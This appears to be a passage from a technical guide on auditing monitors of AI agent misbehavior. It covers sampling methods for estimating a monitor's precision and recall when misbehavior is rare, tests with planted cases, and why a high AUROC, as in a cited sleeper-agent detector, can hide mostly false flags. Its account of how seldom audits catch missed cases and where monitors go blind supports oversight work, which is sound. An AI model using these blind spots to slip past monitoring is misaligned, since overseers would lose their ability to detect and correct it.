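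### What 500 unflagged transcripts can show

The monitor in the running example leaves 9,990,000 transcripts unflagged, and 500 of them contain misbehavior. Suppose reviewers read 500 unflagged transcripts at random and find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of unflagged traffic could still contain misbehavior, which is about 60,000 missed cases. After more than 40 hours of reading, the reviewers would know only that the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 0.8% (500 caught out of 60,500) to 100%.

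Finding one real case in the sample would still leave the number of missed cases very uncertain. Each sampled transcript represents 19,980 transcripts, so one case would give an estimate of about 20,000 missed cases and a recall of 2.4%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the number of missed cases would run from roughly 500 to 110,000.

The true number of missed cases is 500, so about 97.5% of such audits would find none and about 2.5% would find one. The estimate is nearly always zero and occasionally 40 times too high. It is correct on average, but no single audit can give an estimate close to 500. To estimate the number of missed cases to within about 50%, reviewers would need to find around 15 of them, which means reading 300,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

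None of this affects precision at the current threshold, which depends only on the flags. *Dear Algo* (2026) uses the same fact to audit a recommendation system that admits only items an AI judge has rated relevant. The auditors sampled the rarer ratings more heavily, so they needed weights for estimates that covered several ratings. The precision of the admitted items depends on only one group, so that group's weight cancels.

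Precision at a lower threshold depends on unflagged traffic. Suppose the 40,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain 300 of the 500 missed cases. If reviewers read 2,000 of these transcripts, they should find about 15 cases, enough to estimate the total in this band to within about 50%. Lowering the threshold to include the band would produce 50,000 flags, 800 of them real, for a precision of 1.6%.

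Reading transcripts that score just below the threshold also gives an upper limit on recall. If the monitor caught 500 cases and missed about 300 in that band alone, its recall is at most about 63%. The audit gives no useful lower limit, because the other 9,950,000 transcripts could contain tens of thousands of cases, so it can't show that the monitor misses few cases.

Recall has to be calculated from weighted counts of real cases, not by averaging the recall within each band. Every band lies entirely above or below the threshold, so its recall is either 100% or 0%. Averaging these values by band size would give the flag rate, 0.1%.

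### How far to over-sample the flags

*Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (2024) points out that the best allocation of labels for estimating one quantity may not be the best for another. An audit that estimates only precision should label only flagged traffic, but one that also estimates recall needs labels from unflagged traffic too, so its allocation has to be a compromise.

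Shang and colleagues worked out the balance for Yahoo Mail's classifiers. Let k be the number of flagged items divided by the number of unflagged ones. The over-sampling ratio s is how many times likelier a flagged item is to enter the sample than an unflagged one. For a fixed number of labels, the recall estimate has the lowest variance when

**s = (1 ÷ k) × √(odds that an unflagged item is real ÷ odds that a flagged item is real)**

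For an email classifier with a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 56.1%, the best ratio was 1.82. Above that ratio, the interval for precision kept narrowing while the interval for recall widened only slowly. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend over-sampling flagged items in general, since the estimate of precision improves much more than the estimate of recall worsens.

They also calculated how many emails had to be labeled for a margin of 5 percentage points on both rates. A classifier that flagged about one email for every 22 it let pass required labels for 307 flagged and 4,410 unflagged emails. One that flagged about one for every two it let pass required only 141 flagged and 306 unflagged.

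Extremely rare misbehavior is far harder to measure. In the running example, the formula gives a ratio of about 31, but flags are so scarce that 97% of the labels would still go to unflagged transcripts. To estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 1.6 million unflagged transcripts, even after reading every flagged one.

Shang and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with one flagged item for every 20 or 100 unflagged ones. The 95% intervals contained the true value between 92.7% and 96.1% of the time. But the method requires at least 5 to 10 sampled items in each of the four outcomes, including missed cases. In the running example, auditors would have to read about 100,000 unflagged transcripts to expect to find five missed cases.

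Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, spread labels over ten score bands instead of two groups. Their classifier picks out paragraphs about wages from a central bank's interview notes, and flags 7% of all paragraphs. In 1,000 simulated audits, they compared 600 random labels with 60 labels from each band. The spread of the estimates fell from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points for recall, and from 4.5 to 3.6 for precision. (The paper calls these figures variances, but their size fits standard deviations.)

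The large gain for recall depends on the simulation's assumption that low-scored paragraphs are almost never about wages. The lowest band held about 70% of the 400,000 simulated paragraphs, so a single paragraph about wages among the 60 labeled there would have represented about 4,700 such paragraphs.

### Sharing labels between monitors

A developer that retrains its monitor can reuse some of the old labels through the overlap method of Tripathi and colleagues, described in the previous section. One version is a stratified sample with proportional allocation. Its two strata are the items that both the old and new monitors flag and the items that only the new monitor flags.

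Suppose reviewers have labelled a random 500 of the old monitor's 10,000 flags. The retrained monitor raises 8,000 flags, 6,000 of which the old monitor also raised. About 300 of the existing labels fall in this overlap. To sample the other 2,000 flags at the same rate, reviewers need to label only 100 more, giving them a sample of about 400 for the new monitor.

The smaller of the two overlaps limits the saving. In simulations where each classifier shared 85% of its flags with the other, the second classifier needed 84% fewer new labels. When the shared items were 85% of one classifier's flags but only 5% of the other's, the saving was about 5%. Tripathi and colleagues also tried the method on three detectors of offensive text and their majority vote. It saved at least 88% of each detector's labels, with errors similar to those of random sampling. Half of the test texts were offensive, though,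 so monitors for rare misbehavior may overlap much less.

Tripathi and colleagues also show how to compare two classifiers' recall without estimating either one. When both run on the same traffic, the total number of real cases is the same, so the ratio of their recalls equals the ratio of their true positives. If the old monitor has 500 true positives and the retrained one has 600, recall has risen by a fifth, whether from 50% to 60% or from 1% to 1.2%. That comparison may be enough for a developer deciding which monitor to deploy, and it requires no unflagged transcripts.

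### Estimating precision at many thresholds

A team choosing a threshold may want to know the precision at every setting. *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Precision-Recall Estimation* (Sabharwal and Xue, 2018) presents an algorithm for this called AdaStrat. It ranks items by score and estimates the precision of, for example, the top 1,000 items and the whole list. If precision broadly falls as the list gets longer, those two estimates bound the precision at every cutoff in between. Where the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm estimates precision at an intermediate cutoff and repeats the process. Each new estimate reuses labels from the parts of the list that reviewers have already sampled.

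Sabharwal and Xue tested AdaStrat on a ranked list of 3.5 million English paraphrases, which they made by scaling up a smaller labelled list. AdaStrat closely approximated the whole curve with 18 precision estimates and about 24,000 labels. An earlier stratified method needed 234 estimates and 54,000 labels, and conventional random sampling needed 284,000 labels.

Precision on that list stayed above about 40%. Lower precision requires many more labels, because the number needed for each estimate grows with one divided by the square of the lowest precision. At 5% precision, the guarantee would require about 500,000 labels per estimate with the experiment's settings, but the running example has only 10,000 flags. The requirement is this high partly because it comes from a very cautious bound. The formula for relative error in the previous section gives about 29,000 labels for the same 5% margin,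 which is still more than the number of flags.

The assumption that precision falls as the list gets longer can also be wrong. Precision may rise if a monitor gives its highest scores to security researchers doing legitimate work.

### Choosing the bands

Kumar and Raj tried between 2 and 10 bands and found that adding bands did not reliably reduce the variance, although the exact number mattered less once there were enough of them. When they had to set the allocation from a pilot, 6 or 7 bands worked best, because each extra band used up pilot labels. They also compared seven ways of placing the boundaries. Bands covering equal ranges of scores did best on one dataset with proportional allocation, while bands containing equal numbers of items did best on another. An audit expected to find only 20 real cases can't support many bands, so two or three are probably enough. The auditor should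 fix the boundaries before seeing the labels, because moving them afterwards to isolate a cluster of real cases would bias the results.

If reviewers read no transcripts from a band, the formula has no estimate for it. Leaving the band out amounts to assuming that it resembles the others. An auditor can merge it with an adjacent band before sampling starts, or report how the total would change if all or none of its transcripts were real misbehavior.

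A band whose labels include no real cases adds nothing to either the estimate or the calculated variance, even though the band may still contain some. If none of the 250 labeled low-scored flags had been real, the band could still have contained up to about 108 real cases by the rule of three. If the auditor split it into five equal bands with 50 labels each, each band's upper limit would be 6%, and the limits would add up to 540 real cases. Since the five bands have the same sampling rate, the auditor can merge them again and return to 108.

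### When retraining moves the bands

Retraining the monitor changes its scores, so a transcript can move from one band to another, but its label keeps the sampling weight it had when reviewers selected it. A low-scored flag that represented 36 transcripts still represents 36 if the new monitor gives it a high score. Auditors should therefore store the weight with every label. Regrouping the old labels by new score and counting them equally would repeat the mistake that turned 5% into 17%.

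Old labels are least useful for flags that only the new monitor raises, so these flags need a fresh sample. If the new monitor flags 2,000 transcripts that the old monitor did not, the earlier sample of 500 unflagged transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. If it did include one, that label would represent 19,980 transcripts, about ten times the number of new flags.

The number of transcripts in each band also changes from week to week, even without retraining, so the auditor has to count them over the same period the sample covers. If the developer replaced the monitor partway through, transcripts scored before and after the change belong in separate bands.

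## Importance sampling: reading most where cases are likely

A stratified audit gives every transcript in a band the same chance of selection, even if the highest-scored one is far more likely to be a real case than the lowest. Importance sampling bases each transcript's chance of selection on its own score. Reviewers mostly read transcripts that are likely to be real cases, and the auditor uses weights to correct for the uneven selection.

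### Unequal chances and inverse weights

Suppose the auditor makes n draws from N transcripts, and each draw picks transcript i with probability qᵢ. If a transcript comes up twice, reviewers label it once and the auditor counts it twice. Its sampling weight is

**wᵢ = 1 ÷ (n × qᵢ)**

If every transcript has the same chance of being drawn, qᵢ is 1 ÷ N and each sampled transcript stands for N ÷ n transcripts. A transcript with ten times that chance stands for a tenth as many. The auditor estimates the number of bad transcripts by adding up the weights of the bad ones in the sample, then divides that total by N to estimate the base rate.

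This estimate is right on average. Each draw picks a given bad transcript with probability qᵢ and, if it does, adds 1 ÷ (n × qᵢ) to the total, so that transcript adds an average of 1 ÷ n per draw, whatever qᵢ is. Over n draws it adds an average of 1, so the average total is the true number of bad transcripts.

The proof holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as every bad transcript has some chance of being selected and reviewers label correctly. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) found that targeted sampling could introduce noticeable bias in simulations with imperfect reviewers.

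### Precision as a ratio of two weighted sums

The same weights give an estimate of precision:

**p̂ = (sum of wᵢ over sampled flags that are real) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over all sampled flags)**

A developer that knows its total number of flags can divide by that instead. The ratio is useful when the total is unknown, for example when the developer has run a new monitor only on the labelled sample. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) writes recall and several other measures in the same form, so one weighted sample can be used to estimate them all if it covers the transcripts each one depends on.

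The estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two sums that vary from sample to sample, and the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n. For 500 labels in the running example, with the best design for precision described below, the bias is about 0.005 percentage points and the standard error is 0.82 percentage points.

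If yᵢ is 1 for a real flag and 0 for a false one, the variance of the ratio is approximately

**variance ≈ sum of wᵢ² × (yᵢ − p̂)² ÷ (sum of wᵢ)²**

With equal weights, this reduces to the familiar p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n. A useful check on the weights is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative if the weights had nothing to do with the labels:

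**effective sample size = (sum of wᵢ)² ÷ (sum of wᵢ²)**

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) also divides the variance by 1 − 1/n, where n is the effective sample size. This makes the variance slightly larger in small samples.

When precision is low and the total number of flags is known, dividing by that total is usually better than dividing by the sum of the weights. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) found that the second method, the ratio estimate, was less accurate for small probabilities because it is affected by the weights of observations that aren't cases. In the running example, using the known total reduces the standard error from 0.82 to 0.79 points.

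### YouTube's square-root rule

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break each of its rules. Uniform samples often contained no violations of the rarer rules. The ideal sample would contain only videos that break the rule, but drawing it would require knowing which videos those are, so YouTube uses a classifier's score as a substitute for that knowledge.

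For transcripts that all count equally, the variance of the estimated base rate is

**variance = (1 ÷ n) × [sum of yᵢ ÷ (N² × qᵢ) − π²]**

The auditor can only change the first term in the brackets, and doesn't know the labels yᵢ in advance. Liu replaces each one with g(sᵢ), the share of items with that score that are bad. The task is then to minimize the sum of g(sᵢ) ÷ qᵢ while the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one transcript to another cannot help, so g(sᵢ) ÷ qᵢ² must be the same for all of them. This gives

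**qᵢ proportional to √g(sᵢ)**

A transcript that is four times as likely to be bad should have twice the chance of selection. Sampling in proportion to g itself would find more bad transcripts, but the few found at low scores would have such large weights that the variance would be exactly the same as for uniform sampling.

The table applies the rule to the running example, using the four score groups from the previous section. The last column shows the best design for precision.

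| Score group | Transcripts | Bad transcripts | Share of labels, base rate | Share of labels, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scored flags | 1,000 | 320 | 1.1% | 29% |
| Low-scored flags | 9,000 | 180 | 2.6% | 71% |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 300 | 6.9% | 0% |
| All other traffic | 9,950,000 | 200 | 89.4% | 0% |

Under the square-root rule, a high-scored flag is about 126 times as likely to be sampled as a transcript from the last group. Most of the labels still go to that group because it is so large. Reviewers would need about 38,000 labels to estimate the base rate to within 50%, compared with 154,000 under uniform sampling. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 bad transcripts that the monitor scored like ordinary traffic.

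### The best design for precision

An audit of precision alone should sample only flags. A real flag differs from the precision p by 1 − p and a false one differs from it by p. Repeating the derivation with these differences gives the design that Poms and colleagues take from earlier work:

**qᵢ proportional to √[g(sᵢ) × (1 − p)² + (1 − g(sᵢ)) × p²]**

When precision is low, this is close to the square-root rule, except that a flag with almost no chance of being real still has some chance of being sampled. When precision is high, flags that are probably false are sampled more often than flags that are probably real, because the rare false alarms cause most of the uncertainty. At a precision of 95%, a flag that is almost certainly false is 19 times as likely to be sampled as one that is almost certainly real.

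The formula contains p, which the audit is meant to estimate. An auditor can start with a guess and update it as labels arrive. A poor guess makes the audit less efficient, but each label's weight still corrects for the sampling probability the auditor actually used.

### From scores to probabilities

Applying the rule requires knowing the probability that a transcript with a given score is bad, which raw scores seldom provide. Developers often train classifiers on data with extra bad examples, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a much smaller probability in real traffic. Liu therefore recommends estimating g from labels collected in earlier audits.

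One method is to group scores into buckets and calculate the share of bad items in each. But, as with a small pilot sample, the old labels may include no bad items from a low-scored bucket. The estimate for that bucket would then be zero, and the next audit would never sample from it. The other method is to fit a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, which extends the pattern from high scores to low ones. This avoids estimates of zero, but the auditor has to trust the curve where there is little data.

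If the old labels came from an uneven sample, the auditor should weight them to correct for this when fitting the curve. Old labels also go out of date, especially when people try to evade the classifier. If uploaders learn to make bad videos that score low, the share of bad videos at low scores rises. Liu suggests using only recent labels or giving older ones less weight.

Pinterest estimates every day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest simulated deteriorating scores by making the scores of good and bad items overlap more. With 10,000 labels, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence interval widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe. The effective sample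 size hardly changed despite the wider intervals, so they also track how many real cases each sample contains.

### Post-stratification and missing verdicts

The number of draws from each score group varies by chance. With the best design for precision, 500 draws should include about 147 high-scored flags. If they include 160, the weighted sample represents 1,085 high-scored flags instead of the actual 1,000, which inflates the estimated number of real cases among them.

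Post-stratification corrects this by dividing the number of real cases found in each group by the number of labels that group actually received, then multiplying by the group's known size. The best sampling probability is then proportional to √[g × (1 − g)], which is close to √g when cases are rare. In the example, post-stratification reduces the standard error from 0.79 to 0.77 points, about the same as a stratified sample with Neyman allocation.

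Liu also uses post-stratification to handle missing verdicts. If YouTube's reviewers look at the highest-scored videos first, the unfinished reviews will mostly be of low-scored ones. Treating the completed reviews as the whole sample can then bias the estimate. Post-stratification fixes this if bad and good videos with the same score are equally likely to lack a verdict. It does not work if confirming a violation takes extra steps, because bad videos are then more likely to lack one. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

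The estimators also assume that the same item can be drawn more than once. Sampling without repeats can bias an estimate weighted by views if one popular video accounts for a large share of them. Liu suggests splitting such a video into several copies, each with part of its probability. This is a smaller problem when every transcript counts equally. In the 500-label example, only about 18 draws would be repeats.

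Together, importance sampling and post-stratification more than tripled the number of bad videos in YouTube's samples and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%. Uniform sampling would need about twice as many labels to narrow it as much. At Pinterest, samples that used risk scores contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as samples based on views alone. Those ratios overstate the gain in accuracy, because each extra violation has a smaller weight.

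### Real cases with low scores

Suppose we estimate from past labels that only 1 low-scored flag in 10,000 is real, when the true figure is 1 in 50. The square-root rule then assigns about 431 of 500 labels to the high-scored flags and 69 to the low-scored ones. Each sampled high-scored flag represents 2.3 flags, and each sampled low-scored flag represents 131.

There is a 25% chance that the sample contains no real cases from the low-scored flags. The estimated precision would then be about 3.2%, with a standard interval from 2.7% to 3.7%, which excludes the true precision of 5%. Each real case sampled from the low-scored flags adds 1.3 percentage points to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, but its true standard error is 1.54 points, compared with 0.97 for a simple random sample of the flags.

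Estimates of the base rate can go wrong even when the auditor knows g exactly. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 transcripts under the square-root rule and find seven bad ones among the high-scored flags, one among the low-scored flags, one just below the threshold and none in other traffic. The estimated total is about 770 bad transcripts, with a standard interval of roughly 70 to 1,500. Each labeled transcript in other traffic represents about 5,600 transcripts, however, so the sample gives almost no information about how many bad ones are there. Combining Wilson intervals for the four groups, as in the previous section, gives an upper limit of about 22,000 for the total.

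About 3.5% of such audits would find a bad transcript in other traffic. Adding one to the sample above would raise the estimate to about 6,300 and widen the standard interval, which would then run from −4,600 to 17,300. Discarding such transcripts as outliers would bias the estimate downwards.

Liu found the same problem in simulations. In one example with 1,000 labels, samples with no bad items in the low-risk group had standard errors that were 40% too small on average. With 10,000 labels, samples had an average of 6.7 bad items in that group, but about a third had five or fewer, which made their standard errors at least 9% too small. Importance sampling makes this worse because it takes fewer labels from the low-risk group.

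In another test, Liu simulated 4,000 samples at each of several sizes, using five-stratum data designed to resemble YouTube's. Intervals based on the normal distribution covered the true rate too rarely until the sample reached about 100,000 items. The Jeffreys interval also had low coverage in small samples, but it missed in the opposite direction. It effectively adds half a bad item to the count in each stratum, which is too much when bad items are rare, so the whole interval often lay above the true rate.

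A stratified Wilson interval did better. It combines Wilson intervals from the strata but adds fewer imaginary cases to each stratum than a separate interval would. Its coverage was slightly above 95%, and with about 25,000 labels its errors were split fairly evenly between intervals that were too high and too low. Liu cautions that no method is best for every problem.

Sampling too heavily from items with high scores can make an estimate worse, even though reviewers find many more cases. Dobi and colleagues showed this in a simulation by raising the risk score to different powers before sampling. The population had 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and each sample had 10,000 labels.

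| Power of the score | Effect on the confidence interval | Effective sample size, share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% narrower than without scores | 43% |
| 2 | a further 15% narrower | 8% |
| 4 | 2.9 times as wide as at power 1 | 1% |

At power 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but a few labels with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest power that finds enough violations. They also resample each day's labels to get an interval that is less sensitive to extreme weights, and check whether a few heavily weighted violations account for most of the estimate. Their simulated scores were not probabilities, so power 1 in this experiment isn't the same as sampling in proportion to g.

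### Mixing in uniform sampling

Hesterberg's remedy is a defensive mixture. The auditor draws a share λ of the sample uniformly and the rest with the targeted design q:

**q(mixed) = λ ÷ N + (1 − λ) × q**

Every transcript now has at least λ times the chance of being sampled that it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 1 ÷ λ times the uniform weight. For 500 labels from 10,000 flags, the uniform weight is 20, and a λ of 0.1 limits every weight to 200. Hesterberg also shows that in large samples the variance of the ratio estimate is at most 1 ÷ λ times that of simple random sampling. With a λ of 0.5, the variance can therefore at most double.

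The drawback is that some labels go to transcripts the targeted design would have avoided. The table gives standard errors for 500 flags in the running example, assuming the total number of flags is known. The "wrong guess" is the earlier guess that only 1 low-scored flag in 10,000 is real.

| Uniform share λ | Standard error, correct guess | Standard error, wrong guess | Chance of no real low-scored flags, wrong guess |
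|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 points | 1.54 points | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 points | 1.24 points | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 points | 0.97 points | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 points | 0.84 points | 0.5% |

Drawing half the sample uniformly requires only about 7% more labels for the same accuracy if the guess is correct, and nearly halves the standard error if it is wrong. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for difficult problems or when the sample is used for several estimates. Liu suggests the same range.

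Hesterberg tested the idea by estimating a 1% probability from 40 simulated observations. Targeted sampling alone reduced the mean squared error of the unbiased estimate by a factor of 36 compared with simple sampling, but increased the ratio estimate's error by two thirds. Drawing 10% of observations from the original distribution cut the ratio estimate's error by a factor of 17 and raised the unbiased estimate's error by a tenth. Drawing 50% from it almost doubled the unbiased estimate's error compared with targeted sampling alone.

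Drawing exactly λ × n transcripts uniformly is better than deciding at random whether each draw is uniform. In Hesterberg's main example, a power company's risk of running out of oil, fixing the number of uniform draws nearly doubled the efficiency of the ratio estimate for the cost of a shortage. With either method, each transcript's weight is calculated from the mixed probability, whichever part of the sample it came from.

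Hesterberg recommends checking that the weights (the ratios of uniform to actual selection probabilities) average close to 1, that the effective sample size is reasonably large, and that a few observations do not dominate the standard error. With the wrong guess and no mixing, the effective sample size would be only about 85 out of 500, a clear warning. But the sampled weights may look harmless if no observation came from the neglected region. An auditor can avoid this problem by calculating every flag's weight before drawing the sample, since all the scores are already available.

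Uniform sampling cannot solve the problem of 200 bad transcripts hidden among 9,950,000. With 2,000 labels and a λ of 0.5, each sampled transcript from that group would still represent about 5,300 transcripts. Mixing protects against a misleading score, but if the score doesn't help locate these cases, the auditor's task is roughly as hard as it would be with random sampling.

### Updating the design as labels arrive

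Marchant and Rubinstein sample in stages so that they don't have to rely on a fixed guess. After each stage, they use the new labels to update the estimated chance that each item is a real case, then recalculate the sampling probabilities. Each label keeps the weight from the stage in which its item was drawn. The estimate approaches the true value as labels accumulate, as long as every relevant item keeps some chance of selection and the weights don't become too extreme.

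They tested the method on seven datasets for tasks such as matching duplicate records and detecting credit card fraud. The datasets had between 20,000 and 676,267 items, and the most unbalanced one had 3,381 negative items for every real case. They estimated the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

With 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on every dataset except one of the record-matching tasks. On another, random sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that targeted likely cases. Adapting helped little when the classifier's initial probabilities were accurate, and random sampling was competitive when real cases were common.

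Poms and colleagues focused on audits with fewer than 300 labels. Their algorithm starts with a batch of 10 labels and doubles the batch size each time. Between batches, it fits a curve that converts scores to probabilities and never falls as the score rises. They tested the algorithm on image classifiers that each look for one of 1,000 categories, with roughly one matching image in 1,000.

The algorithm needed fewer than 100 labels to bring its mean squared error for F1 below 0.01, in some comparisons as few as a tenth of the labels other methods needed. It also did better than a version that used the raw scores as probabilities. However, a mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That may be accurate enough to compare image classifiers, but the error is too large to distinguish a monitor with 5% precision from one with 1%.

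Part of the gain came from ignoring low-scored images. In early batches, the algorithm samples only from the top-ranked images, a few times as many as the classifier has flagged, and it extends the range later. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss real cases, but found that the reduction in variance outweighed the bias. For a monitor, the restriction would not bias the precision estimate, because all the flags lie within the range. It could inflate the recall estimate, because an audit that stops just below the threshold gives only an upper limit, as in the previous section.

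The estimated variances closely matched the variation between ten independent runs, but were slightly too low for the smallest samples. Labels chosen for one image classifier were also useful for testing others, with a mean squared error at most twice that of labels chosen for the classifier being tested. This suggests that a developer could reuse a weighted sample to compare similar monitors.

### Combining strata with weights

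In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) used proportional allocation between strata and importance sampling within each one. They estimated classifiers' overall error rates, not precision, on six datasets.

The table shows the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each method. A value of 2 means that each label was about as useful as two labels from random sampling.

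| Dataset and error rate | Labels | Strata only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, images (0.99%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer (2.46%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default (18.88%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Everyday objects, images (18.83%) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Everyday objects, images (18.83%) | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Handwritten digits, pen data (3.78%) | 40 | not listed | 2.28 | 2.52 |
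| Handwritten digits, pen data (3.78%) | 80 | not listed | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Company data (0.44%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data (0.44%) | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination did better than weights alone in six of the nine comparisons. It did worse with 750 labels for everyday objects, 80 for pen data and 2,500 for company data. Of these three differences, only the one on pen data is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the simulations, and several of the improvements are also within that uncertainty. The breast cancer result shows the combination's main attraction, since it performed well even though weights alone were slightly worse than random sampling. On the digit images, adaptive importance sampling beat the combination, with a value of 10.31 for 100 labels and 12.82 for 1,400.

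Proportional allocation may explain the losses, because it prevents importance sampling from sending most labels to the strata where errors are concentrated. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination does better only if removing the random variation between strata improves precision more than this restriction reduces it. If an auditor used the running example's four score groups as strata, proportional allocation would give 99.5% of the labels to the last group. Strata such as product or language would suit the method better, because the auditor could still sample high scores more heavily within each one.

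The lowest error rate in these tests was 0.44%, or about 1 in 230. Marchant and Rubinstein's rarest cases were about 1 in 3,400, roughly 300 times as common as misbehavior that occurs once in a million transcripts. At one in a million, the running example's flags would include only about 5 real cases. Importance sampling might find them with less reading, but no choice of weights could produce the 100 or so needed for a relative error of 20%.

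## Tests with planted cases

When samples of live traffic contain too few real cases to measure a monitor's recall, a developer can make some itself. It runs the monitor on these planted cases to measure recall, and on benign transcripts to measure the false positive rate. Together with an assumed base rate, these give the precision:

**precision = π × t ÷ [π × t + (1 − π) × f]**

This is Bayes' rule from the first section, written as a probability instead of odds. Suppose the developer in the running example plants 200 cases, and the monitor flags 100 of them and 19 of 20,000 benign transcripts. Recall is then 50%, the false positive rate is 0.095%, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is 5%.

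Calculating precision directly from the test's flags would give 100 ÷ 119, or 84%, which overstates precision in real traffic because planted cases are far more common in the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision between 97% and 99% on test data in which 144 of 165 agent runs had failed. One detector had a recall of 63% at a false positive rate of 10%, so its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, 6% if 1% failed, and 0.06% if 1 in 10,000 failed.

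The benign transcripts should come from live traffic if possible, because false positive rates vary greatly from one set of benign transcripts to another. Abbasi and colleagues ran the released monitor AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two benchmarks. Recall was 87% on the first and 88% on the second, but the monitor flagged 31.3% of benign sessions in the first and 3.8% in the second. If 2% of sessions were attacks, these rates would give a precision of 5.4% on the first benchmark and 32% on the second.

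### How errors in the inputs combine

Recall and the false positive rate are both estimates, and their errors multiply when the developer divides one by the other. It is easiest to add them up on a logarithmic scale. If the monitor flags x planted cases and y benign transcripts, the natural logarithm of the estimated odds that a flag is real has a variance of about

**(1 − t) ÷ x + (1 − f) ÷ y**

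In the example, this is 0.5 ÷ 100 plus about 1 ÷ 19, or 0.058, so the standard error is 0.24. To get a 95% interval, we multiply and divide the odds by e^(1.96 × 0.24), which is 1.6. This gives a precision between 3.2% and 7.8%. The approximation becomes unreliable when either count is close to zero.

About 91% of the variance comes from the 19 false alarms, so doubling the number of benign transcripts would narrow the interval to 3.6%–6.9%, while doubling the number of planted cases would narrow it only to 3.2%–7.7%.

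The interval leaves out the uncertainty in the base rate, which is often larger. If the true base rate could plausibly be three times higher or lower than assumed, the interval for precision widens to about 1.6%–15%. A developer without a good estimate of the base rate can report precision at several possible values of it.

### Showing that false alarms are rare enough

Suppose the developer wants to show that the false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the test needs about 300,000 benign transcripts with no flags. If the monitor flags one, the developer needs about 474,000 in total.

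A monitor can easily fail this test even if it meets the standard. A monitor whose actual false positive rate is 1 in 200,000 has a 22% chance of flagging none of 300,000 benign transcripts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the chance is 74%.

If a monitor has 50% recall and a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000, its precision is at least 83% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, but could be as low as 4.8% at a base rate of 1 in a million. To show that at least half of all flags are correct at the lower base rate, the developer would need to test the monitor on about 6 million benign transcripts with no false positives.

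These numbers are more manageable than they look, because reviewers only have to read the flagged transcripts and count the false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 300,000 transcripts of live traffic contains about 30 real cases, and the running example's monitor would flag about 15 of them. Reviewers don't need to find the rest, because so few cases make almost no difference to the number of benign transcripts.

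Most published tests are much smaller. One detector from Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision was 100%, but the upper bound on its false positive rate is 0.4%. With its recall of 76% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision could be below 2%.

### Why a high AUROC can hide mostly false flags

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots a monitor's recall against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. The curve covers false positive rates from 0% to 100%, but a monitor for rare misbehavior is useful only when that rate is very low. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so recall in that region can change AUROC by at most 0.001.

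When misbehavior is rare, a monitor with a higher AUROC can have much lower precision. In a hypothetical example, one monitor scores half of all bad transcripts above every benign one and the other half no better than chance, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75. A second monitor scores all bad transcripts between the 91st and 99th percentiles of benign scores, spread evenly, which gives it an AUROC of 0.95. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, the first monitor can catch half of the bad ones with almost no false alarms, while the second can't exceed about 0.11% precision at any threshold.

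A published detector for sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, has an AUROC of at least 0.97. The table shows its recall at three false positive rates and what those results would imply at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Flags per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 2.5% | 40 |
| 1% | 89% | 0.89% | 113 |
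| 5% | 97% | 0.19% | 518 |

Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% lets the monitor catch about 3.5 times as many cases, but reviewers have to read about 140 more flags for each additional case caught. At 26% recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0026% for half of the flags to be real, roughly 39 times lower than the lowest rate in the table.

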